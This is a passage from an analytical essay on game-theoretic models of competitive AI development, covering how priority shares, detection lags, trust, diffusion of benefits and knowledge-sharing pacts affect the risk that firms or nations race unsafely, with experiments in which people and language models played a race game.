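| What a setback destroys | Mutual safety is an equilibrium above (φ = 1) | Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium below (φ = 1) | Mutual safety is an equilibrium above (φ = 0.2) | Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium below (φ = 0.2) |
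|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careless nation's prize and income | 0.515 | 0.921 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Those and its adoption gain | 0.515 | 0.921 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Everything, for both nations | 0.515 | Any risk | 0.19 | Any risk |

Wide adoption helps most when a disaster would destroy the adoption gain and each nation can avoid it by being careful. If the disaster is shared, wide adoption makes it possible for both nations to be careful at much lower levels of risk, but it can't rule out both being reckless. It can if each careless nation adds a separate danger, because two careless nations then both survive with probability (1 − *p*)², and the last row matches the one above it. A nation's reason to be careful therefore depends more on whether its own care lowers the risk to what it values than on who suffers.

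### Which harms are private

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues treat a setback as private because, they argue, AI risks fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone. They contrast this with climate change, where all parties share the danger. They compare an AI race to one between drug companies, which might cut corners in clinical trials to be first with a cure for cancer.

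However, if a faulty product hurts its users, the developer suffers only through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The drug company in the comparison could endanger patients and still keep its profits if nobody traced the harm back to the trial. The next table sorts some possible harms by who bears them.

| Harm | Careless competitor | Its rivals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product fails and customers leave | Loses heavily | Gain customers | Lose little |
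| A system harms people who can't prove who was responsible | Loses little | Lose little | Lose heavily |
| An accident leads governments to ban the technology | Loses heavily | Lose heavily | Lose its benefits |
| People permanently lose control of a superintelligence | Loses everything | Lose everything | Lose everything |

Only the first row matches the game closely. In the second, a company acts as though the risk were smaller than it is. Suppose unsafe development has a 60 percent chance of a setback, but the setback costs the company only half of what it has earned. Against a safe rival in the worked example, the company expects 0.7 × 121.6 = 85 from being unsafe and 59 from being safe. If a setback cost it everything it had earned, it would expect only 0.4 × 121.6 = 49 from being unsafe. Making companies pay for the harm they cause can therefore turn a race in which only unsafe development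 is stable into one in which safe development can also be stable.

Liability can't do the same for the last row, since no one would survive to collect damages. People who call for a slower race worry most about this danger, and a private setback is a poor model of it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a setback may have repercussions for other participants or for society. A private setback better describes ordinary commercial competition, where a company worries about recalls, lawsuits and its reputation.

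### People playing the race

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a company racing against one other participant. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. Players saw each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. A player who was unsafe in every round reached the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

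Excluding the first round, people chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later. Participants' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict how they played.

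The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a player made an unsafe choice. Controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had been unsafe as after the opponent had been safe. Players could have been retaliating, afraid of losing ground or imitating their opponent.

The effect of falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and is not significant when the analysis excludes the player's first move (*p* = 0.11). Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that those who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. This may be because people who like unsafe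 development both get ahead and keep choosing it, which would hide a real effect of falling behind.

People also responded to risk far less than the theory predicts. When success strongly influences which strategies spread in a simulated population, unsafe choices fall from about 98 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent to about 2 percent at a maximum risk of 90 percent. The simulation fits the participants best when this influence is weak. Equilibrium calculations like those above may therefore indicate whether incentives make people act more or less safely, but they are a poor guide to the size of the change.

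### Language models playing the race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Their two-player comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 60 sequences of play from each. The models received a written description of the state of the race and chose at the same time, and a separate program calculated the results.

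Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate for people was 56 percent. The next table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk. The human rates leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash |
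|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, making the unsafe choice nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

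Individual people varied much more than repeated runs of the same model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fit one of three. A model can therefore have an average close to the human one and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 54 percent of the time, almost the same as people, but its choices depended little on its opponent's last move.

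How well the models understood the race is also unclear. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required it to update the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are weak evidence of how an AI company or a government would behave, and they may not even show how the same models would act in a real task.

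Both experiments fixed the prize at 100 points, so neither tested the prediction that competitors take more care when finishing first is worth less. A small change to the human experiment would test it, and the 60 percent risk group would suit the test well. With the original prize, a player facing an unsafe rival expects 27.2 points from playing unsafe and 5.4 from playing safe. Suppose that in a second group, both players received 80 points, which a setback would wipe out, and the winner received 20 more. The player would then expect 43.2 from playing unsafe and 85.4 from playing safe. If a third group kept the 80 points even after a setback, playing unsafe would again be better, by 91.2 to 85.4. The reward for finishing first would be the same in the second and third groups, so if people were more careful in the second, the reason would be what they stood to lose.

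## Whether rivals can watch each other and slow down together

In most of the models so far, each competitor decides once how careful to be and can't respond to what its rival does. Real competitors can watch each other for years and speed up or slow down in response. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask what makes such an agreement hard.

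### When the next step stops being worth the risk

In the basic version of their model, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

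Suppose the firms are level and one of them expects the other to stop now. Let *y* be its yearly profit, *r* the discount rate, λ (lambda) the hazard, and α (alpha) the proportional rate at which its own progress raises its profit. If it stops too, it keeps *y* a year forever, which is worth *y*/*r*. If it continues alone for a short time *t*:

1. Its profit grows by a fraction α*t*, a gain of α*t* × *y*/*r*.
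2. A disaster occurs with probability λ*t*, an expected loss of λ*t* × *y*/*r*.

The firm therefore continues only while α is greater than λ. This condition is the most optimistic case for continuing, because it assumes that the rival's technology stays where it is. Once stopping is better even under this assumption, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that development never goes past this point in any equilibrium.

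The profit *y* appears on both sides and cancels. Multiplying every profit by ten therefore changes nothing, as in the precipice model.

The second consequence, which matters more for the argument about wide adoption, is that firms stop development at the same point whether a rival's progress is ruinous or nearly harmless to them. Suppose profits have the form exp(α*a* − β*b*), where *a* is a firm's own capability, *b* is its rival's, and β (beta) is the rate at which the rival's progress lowers the firm's profit. The firms stop when the hazard reaches α, whatever β is.

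The next table shows this for a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.2 a year. The last column assumes that a common rule makes both firms stop on the date that suits them best as a pair, which is when the hazard reaches α − β. (The numbers here and in the next two tables follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas but don't appear in their papers.)

| Own gain α | Harm from rival β | Firms stop after | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster under a common rule |
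|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 11.5 years | 36% | 22% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 11.5 years | 36% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 8.0 years | 18% | 0 |

Reducing the harm from a rival's progress, as in the second row, doesn't lower the risk. It moves the date the firms would choose together closer to the one they reach separately, which only makes them more satisfied with the risk they face. Halving the gain from their own progress halves the risk.

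Wide adoption helps in this model only if it lowers α, which depends on where the gains from adoption come from. If a nation benefits mainly from installing systems that already exist, another year of progress at the frontier might raise its total gain by 2 percent instead of 10. With α at 0.02, both nations stop after 3.5 years and the chance of disaster is 5 percent. But if each advance at the frontier also makes adoption more valuable in both countries, a nation that makes the advance still gets the full 10 percent, and its rival's benefit gives it no reason to stop sooner. Ding's work supports both possibilities. He expects adoption to take decades, which suggests a low α, but he also says that general-purpose technologies keep improving for a long time.

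The harm from a rival and the gain from one's own progress may also be hard to separate. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a prize, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly a firm's share depends on its lead. At a tie, a firm's proportional gain from its own progress is the growth rate of the prize plus γ/2. If leads come to matter less, γ falls, so a firm gains less by moving ahead and loses less by falling behind. Wide adoption would then make the firms stop earlier.

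### Slow detection and distrust

In this model, each firm stops because it knows the other will see it stop. If there is a delay before the rival finds out, the first firm to stop loses ground while the rival carries on, and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh examine this with a constant hazard higher than α, so each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other would. For example, with α = 0.10, β = 0.04, a hazard of 12 percent a year and a discount rate of 10 percent, each firm expects 10 times its current yearly profit if both stop now, and 6.25 times if both race until a disaster. A firm that stops while its rival never does expects only 3.85 times.

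A firm that stops first gets something between 3.85 and 10, depending on how soon its rival notices. Endless racing is an equilibrium if the average detection lag is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (*r*α)

which is 6 years here. With a shorter lag, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time, but there may be a standoff first, because each firm would rather be the second to stop. With an average lag of one month, outlasting the rival is worth about a month and a half of profit, and each month of waiting costs about 0.6 of a month's profit. Neither firm would hold out for long, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the expected overrun is roughly proportional to the detection lag.

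They then suppose that each firm might face a rival that will never stop. Assuming the firms detect a stop instantly, they can avoid endless racing only if a rival is likely enough to be rational. The last column of this table gives the lowest probability that suffices.

| Own gain α | Harm from rival β | Detection lag above which endless racing is an equilibrium | Trust needed with instant detection |
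|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 6 years | 39% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 3 years | 59% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 22 years | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 16 years | 21% |

Here β does matter, and lowering it, perhaps surprisingly, makes a joint slowdown harder. When a rival's progress does less harm, a long race hurts each firm less, so firms have less reason to risk stopping first. If wide adoption reduces only that harm, the firms need faster detection and more trust than before. If it also lowers α, as in the last row, they can slow down together with much slower detection and much less trust.

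Companies that normally release new systems every few months would probably notice within three years if a rival had stopped, so distrust seems a bigger obstacle than slow detection in this example. Firms need less trust when the danger is greater. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, which has a hazard of 1 a year, firms that detect a stop instantly need only about a 5 percent chance that their rival is rational.

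Faster detection can also do harm. It helps a firm that wants to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to keep going until there is proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, they can't stop together. With the numbers in the first row and a 75 percent chance that the rival is rational, the outcome depends on the average lag as follows:

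- Above about 7.7 years (and up to 25), stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Between about 3.5 and 7.7 years, the firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Below 3.5 years, stopping first starts to pay. With a lag of one year, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 10 percent.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, while a large one would help. This result depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A company that could restart its research would risk less by stopping first, but Fudenberg and Koh leave that case to later work.

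### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh study a version of this question in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In their model, each of two firms can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research has made safe. Above that level the hazard is positive, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

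The paper compares two patterns of behavior. In *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. In *pacing*, firms that are level at the safe limit advance together at speed *g*, so they never take a risk. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed to catch up, and the leader decides when to slow down and wait for it.

Which pattern can last depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safe limit exactly as costly as it really is. If profits again have the form exp(α*a* − β*b*), the cutoffs come from two comparisons:

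1. Firms that pace together have profits that grow at the rate *g*(α − β). Racing raises the growth rate to α − β but adds the hazard. Pacing is at least as good for both when the hazard is no less than (1 − *g*)(α − β).
2. A leader whose rival always races can slow to speed *g* for a while. This costs it (1 − *g*)α in growth and avoids the hazard. The rival's progress is the same either way, so β drops out. Racing stops being the best reply when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

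Below the first cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing. Between the cutoffs, both patterns are equilibria. Above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

| Own gain α | Harm from rival β | Safety speed *g* | Pacing possible from | Constant racing possible up to | Longest concealment at a 4% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 9.3 years |
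| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 5% | Pacing impossible |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | No limit |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.2% | 2% | No limit |

At an effective hazard of 4 percent a year, firms in the first row can sustain either pacing or racing. In the second row, a rival's progress does less harm, so the firms gain more from growing quickly together, and only racing can last. If α is halved instead, only pacing can last of the two. As in the earlier paper, wide adoption makes the firms more careful because it reduces the return on their own progress, while reducing the harm from a rival's progress makes restraint harder.

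Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that stay within the safe limit give up less growth. But it also keeps racing firms closer to the limit, which makes racing less dangerous if the hazard rises with distance from the limit. A racing equilibrium can therefore still exist even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

A leader that slows down can lose its lead, so its choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows to the speed of safety research until its rival draws level. If the rival then keeps to that speed too, neither firm is ever in danger again. If the rival races regardless, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to make a leader race when it expects no cooperation.

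Firms can also pace because each threatens to race forever if the other breaks the pattern. This threat supports pacing at the same hazards, starting from the first cutoff. But when profits grow quickly enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, there is an equilibrium in which firms take turns developing beyond the safe limit, and both earn more than they would by pacing. An agreement that maximizes the firms' profits could therefore still put everyone else at risk.

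### Hidden capabilities

A company usually builds a system some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay by assuming that each firm sees only what its rival has deployed, and that new internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period. Profits and danger also begin only at deployment.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed gains 1 − *g* of a year's progress for every year it stays hidden. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay before its rival can react is one year, the firm gets half a year ahead and keeps that lead even if the rival then races. The last column of the table gives the longest delay at which the threat of racing still deters a secret switch. It is 9.3 years in the first row but falls quickly as the hazard approaches the first cutoff. At a hazard of 3.2 percent, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is under 1.5 years. Above the second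 cutoff, hidden progress doesn't matter, because a firm would rather stay within the safe limit even if its rival raced.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organization METR. In their model, a shorter delay never makes pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster detection can prevent firms from stopping together. The difference seems to come from Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions that firms can speed up again after slowing down and that neither suspects the other is incapable of restraint. Whether better monitoring always helps therefore depends on how easily firms can reverse a pause and how much they trust each other initially.

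Both papers model just two firms, with identical payoffs, and assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government that counted its citizens' deaths as a loss would have more reason to slow down than these firms do.

### When a laggard gambles

A laggard in the pacing equilibrium tries to catch up by working faster. It could also deploy a system it doesn't yet understand. The preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state would do this.

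In their model, two states gain knowledge by chance, moving from level 1 to level 3. In each period a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it knows how to build is the most likely to win the race but the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 2 can deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 there is no danger. Enmity *e* means the same as in the precipice model.

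Suppose both states are at level 2. If they wait for level 3, each wins half the time, so each has an expected loss of *e*/2 compared with certain victory. Either state could also deploy the weaker version now. Let *f* be the chance that this ends the race, by victory or by disaster, and *d* the chance of disaster.

1. With probability *f*, the state avoids the expected loss of *e*/2, a gain of *fe*/2.
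2. With probability *d*, it suffers a disaster, a loss of *d*.
3. It therefore waits only if *e* is no more than 2*d*/*f*.

With *f* at one half and *d* at 1 percent, the states wait only if enmity is 0.04 or less. If a disaster destroys only the gain from AI, enmity equals the priority share φ, so wide adoption would have to account for at least 96 percent of that gain for the states to wait. This condition is far stricter than the one in the precipice model, although the risk the states accept at this point is small.

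Laggards create a larger risk. A state at level 1 has no version that it understands well, so anything it deploys carries the full risk. Stafford and colleagues find that it will take that risk if enmity is high and its limited technology has a good chance of working. It has little to lose because it already expects to lose the race. In that case the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a safer version. At moderate enmity, or if its technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

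This differs from the public-information version of the precipice model, where a close race between two states is always more dangerous than an uneven one. The models' results on enmity are consistent, however. Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never raises the minimum risk the states can reach in equilibrium. They also give examples in which their main results hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when there are more than two states.

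### When safer technology increases the danger

In this model, safety research lowers the chance of disaster each time a state deploys the technology, but it may also lead states to deploy it when they otherwise would not have.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version that a state can build has a risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything until they are level, and then they use the weaker version, with a risk of 5 percent. If the risk of the powerful version is below about 17 percent, both states always use it. They give the results as a graph, but their assumptions are enough to calculate the total chance that the race ends in disaster:

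| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Wait, then use the weaker version if level | 4% |
| 16% | Always use the most powerful version | 17% |
| 5% | Always use the most powerful version | 5% |

Reducing the powerful version's risk from 21 to 16 percent makes a disaster about four times as likely, because competitors start using it. Further research then makes a disaster less likely, but even at a risk of 5 percent, the race is slightly more dangerous than when the powerful version was too risky to use.

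Stafford and colleagues mention autonomous weapons as a possible case. Major military powers have held back from deploying fully autonomous robots partly because they fear horrific mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead while the risk is still substantial. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results reduce the risk by a lot.

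At higher enmity, states use the powerful version even when it is quite dangerous, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. Wide adoption would lower enmity, which would make states more cautious but also make small safety improvements more likely to backfire. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so behavior changes in sudden jumps. With more levels, the increase in risk might be more gradual.

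### Paying a laggard with knowledge

If a laggard is dangerous, the leader might offer it something to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager, studies such a bargain. In its model, two states do research to reach a breakthrough, transformative AI, without knowing how many discoveries it will take. Each discovery along the way brings a smaller benefit, and research sometimes causes failures that harm both states.

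Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Every time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing research itself, and there are fewer failures because only one state is doing research.

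The pact works only if both sides prefer it to a race. In one example in *The IAEA Solution*, winning brings a benefit of 1 in every later period and losing brings a loss of 4:

- With a gap of one discovery, the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.
- With a gap of two, both sides accept.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses, because it will probably win without sharing anything.

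High stakes therefore restrict the pact to a narrow range of gaps, but lowering the stakes doesn't necessarily help. If the loss from finishing second falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it would have too little to fear from a race. Wide adoption would reduce that loss, which alone is enough to end the pact in this example.

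In the example, however, two states split the benefit of any discovery they both have. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, so the leader loses 0.45 in every later period for each one it shares. If Ding is right, a nation's gain from using a technology at home depends much less on whether a rival uses it too. The leader would then lose little by sharing, and it might accept the pact at gaps where it refuses in the example. Stafford and Trager don't analyze this case.

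A leader could instead pay the laggard to stop research, but such a deal can fail. The gap grows while the laggard does no research, until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, which preserves the laggard's threat to resume racing. Stafford and Trager also find that the knowledge-sharing pact can survive, under some conditions, when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. Secret research is less tempting if the breakthrough is far away or failures are very harmful.

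Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other states. Many of those states, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and the rest. The final text of 1968 committed members to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

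How much the sharing contributed is uncertain. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also discouraged countries from building bombs, and that some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The treaty is evidence that laggards will sometimes accept knowledge in return for restraint. But it came after the leading states had built the bomb, so they no longer risked losing the race by sharing. A state still competing to reach advanced AI first would be giving its knowledge to a rival that might overtake it.

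## Whose prize counts: governments, laboratories and the most eager competitor

Ding's theory is about what nations gain from AI, but companies make most of the choices about how carefully to build it. A company can lose most of its profits to a rival in the same city while its country loses nothing. The company's priority share φ can therefore be high even if Ding is right that its country's is low.

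### A laboratory's prize and its nation's prize

Suppose safe AI would bring a nation 900 through adoption, whoever built it, and another 100 in profits if one of its own laboratories finished first. The nation has two laboratories. The winner would take 80 of the profits and the other would take 20. (All these numbers are invented.)

- For each laboratory, φ is (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75.
- For the nation, φ is zero in the race between its own laboratories, because it gets 1,000 either way.
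- Against a foreign laboratory, the nation's φ is 100/1,000 = 0.1.

In the precipice model with µ = 0.5, the two laboratories choose *s* = 0.5/(2 × 0.75) = 0.33. The expected value for the nation is then 333, compared with 1,000 under full care. Its government would want a common rule requiring full care. The laboratories would want one too, because each would expect 50 with the rule and only 17 without it.

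A foreign competitor makes the government's choice harder. Take the worst case for restraint, in which the nation's laboratories are sure to win if the government leaves them alone and sure to lose if it restrains them. The nation expects 1,000 × *s* from its own careless laboratories and 900 times the foreign system's safety level if the foreigner wins. It does better by restraining its laboratories when

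foreign safety level > own safety level / (1 − φ)

Here that means 0.33/0.9 = 0.37. A government that accepted the diffusion view would rather lose to a rival only slightly more careful than its own companies. At a national φ of 0.5, the rival's safety level would have to exceed 0.67, and once φ passes two thirds, no rival is safe enough. (Military and intelligence uses may keep a government's φ high even if adoption drives economic growth.)

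A nation may keep its lead even if its companies show restraint, though. Amodei says American AI companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead China by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that delayed by three months on its own could therefore lose first place. If every American company delayed by three months, they would use up only a quarter to a half of a lead that size over China.

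Fixed bills can raise a laboratory's priority share further. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however its business does. Suppose a leading laboratory sells 150, a trailing one sells 90, and each has fixed bills of 80. The trailing laboratory's sales are 40 percent lower, but its profit is 86 percent lower (10 instead of 70), so φ is 0.86. The two laboratories would choose *s* = 0.63 if they compared sales, but only 0.29 if they compared profits. Anthropic does have large reserves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the company's share prospectus, notes that it had about $131 billion on hand at the end of June 2026, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion.

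The evidence on how customers treat a laboratory that falls behind is mixed. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, but many of those customers may have upgraded from an older Claude. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, yet Anthropic took nearly two thirds of the spending, which suggests a large reward for having the best model. But TechCentral.ie reports that no paid model has stayed on top for long. Anthropic's revenue also grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, when thezvi thinks its models were relatively weak, though that was down from 145 percent in the previous quarter.

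A government can change its laboratories' incentives without limiting their speed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that companies would join common standards to win government customers, keep access to lucrative markets and get public help with compliance costs. If a careful laboratory could count on that business even when it finished second, its priority share would fall.

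### The most eager competitor sets the level

So far, every competitor in a race has had the same priority share. The shares would differ if one government accepted the diffusion view and its rival didn't. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyzes a race between players who value winning differently.

Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own system. Looser restrictions make the system stronger and more likely to win, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Every player uses its system, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses.

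A player with tighter restrictions than its rival can loosen them to the rival's level and improve its odds of winning without adding to the danger. All the players therefore end up at the same level, even those that barely care about winning. None of them gains by tightening alone, because it would fall behind without reducing the danger. A shared level can last as long as no player wants to loosen further. Because the player that values winning most has the strongest reason to loosen, only its valuation determines which shared levels can last.

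Let the payoff be *w* from winning safely, 0 from a rival's safe win and −1 from a catastrophe. If a disaster destroys only the gain from AI, *w* = φ/(1 − φ), so *w* is 4 when the priority share φ is 0.8 and 0.25 when it is 0.2. Let *k* measure decisiveness, so that a system 1 percent stronger than a rival's has about *k* percent better odds of winning. (Polborn writes π and α for *w* and *k*.) As in his numerical example, the chance of catastrophe *P* rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. Suppose *N* players have equally loose restrictions and one of them loosens its own by a tiny fraction ε.

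1. Its chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, rises by *k*ε(*N* − 1)/*N*². The expected gain is (1 − *P*) × *wk*ε(*N* − 1)/*N*².
2. The chance of catastrophe rises by ε*P*. A catastrophe costs the player 1 plus its expected prize of *w*/*N*, so the expected loss is ε*P*(1 + *w*/*N*).
3. At the safest level that can last, the two are equal, which gives

*P*/(1 − *P*) = *kw*(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* + *w*))

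With two players, *k* = 3 and *w* = 4, the right side is 12/12 = 1, so *P* is 50 percent. Any looser level, including no restrictions at all, is also an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the danger alone. Polborn treats the safest equilibrium as the one players would naturally settle on, and it is the only equilibrium if they move in turn.

### When only one state accepts the diffusion view

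The next table compares this model with the no-information version of the precipice model at µ = 0.5. Neither source includes these calculations.

| State A's φ | State B's φ | Chance of disaster, Polborn's model | Chance of disaster, precipice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 14% | 0 |

In Polborn's model, the danger falls only if both A and B change their minds. If only A does, it still matches B's restrictions, because tighter ones would only make it more likely to lose.

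In the precipice model, A's change of mind removes more than a third of the risk, because A takes more care and its care counts whenever it wins. The middle row comes from two conditions. Let *u* = 1 − (*s*_A − *s*_B)/µ. A's chance of winning is then *u*²/2, and each unit of safety that either state gives up adds *u*/µ to its own chance. Setting each state's expected loss from a small cut equal to its expected gain gives

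- for A, *u*²/2 = (*u*/µ)(*s*_A − 0.8*s*_B)
- for B, 1 − *u*²/2 = (*u*/µ)(*s*_B − 0.2*s*_A)

The solution is *u* = 0.81, *s*_A = 0.64 and *s*_B = 0.54. A wins 33 percent of the time, so the chance of a safe outcome is 0.33 × 0.64 + 0.67 × 0.54 = 0.57.

A could still reduce the danger in Polborn's model if it could bind itself. Suppose A commits to restrictions that carry a 14 percent risk, the level both states would choose if they agreed with Ding. B's chance of winning at risk *P* is then *q* = *P*³/(*P*³ + 0.143³), and its expected payoff, 4*q*(1 − *P*) − *P*, is highest when *P* is about 26 percent. At that point B already has an 85 percent chance of winning, so taking more risk isn't worth it. The danger is about half what it was, and A's expected payoff improves from −0.44 to −0.23 even though it will probably lose the race. Without the commitment, A would be tempted to catch up, and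 the two would return to 50 percent.

The most eager player may well be a company. The formula would give a risk of 7 percent if the two governments made the decisions, each with a priority share of 0.1, and 47 percent if two laboratories made them, each with a share of 0.75. In this model, a government's belief in diffusion lowers the risk only if the government acts on it by setting rules its companies have to follow.

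Polborn also considers a version in which a stronger system costs money to build. Players that value winning much less than the others may then hold back, but the most eager player still determines whether a shared level can last.

### Why more players can mean less recklessness

Polborn finds that, if *w* is at most 1, a race is most dangerous with two players, and each additional player makes the others more careful. But in the precipice model without information, adding teams increases the danger. The next table shows both results, again with *k* = 3 and µ = 0.5.

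| Number of players | Polborn, φ = 0.2 | Polborn, φ = 0.8 | Precipice, φ = 0.2 | Precipice, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 50% | 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 13% | 53% | 17% | 79% |
| 5 | 11% | 52% | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 8% | 44% | 75% | 94% |

The models differ on whose carelessness can cause a disaster. In the precipice model only the winner's system matters, so a team that will probably lose has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's model every system is in use, and a player that goes beyond the shared level endangers itself whether it wins or loses. Its own loss doesn't depend on how many others die, but its gain shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because a slightly stronger system is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

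His result needs *w* below 1, which here means φ below 0.5. He considers this a mild assumption, since a player with *w* = 1 would be indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between victory and the end of the world. The assumption seems right for most people facing extinction. But a company that could lose only its business can easily have a φ of 0.8, and in that case adding a third player makes the race slightly more dangerous.

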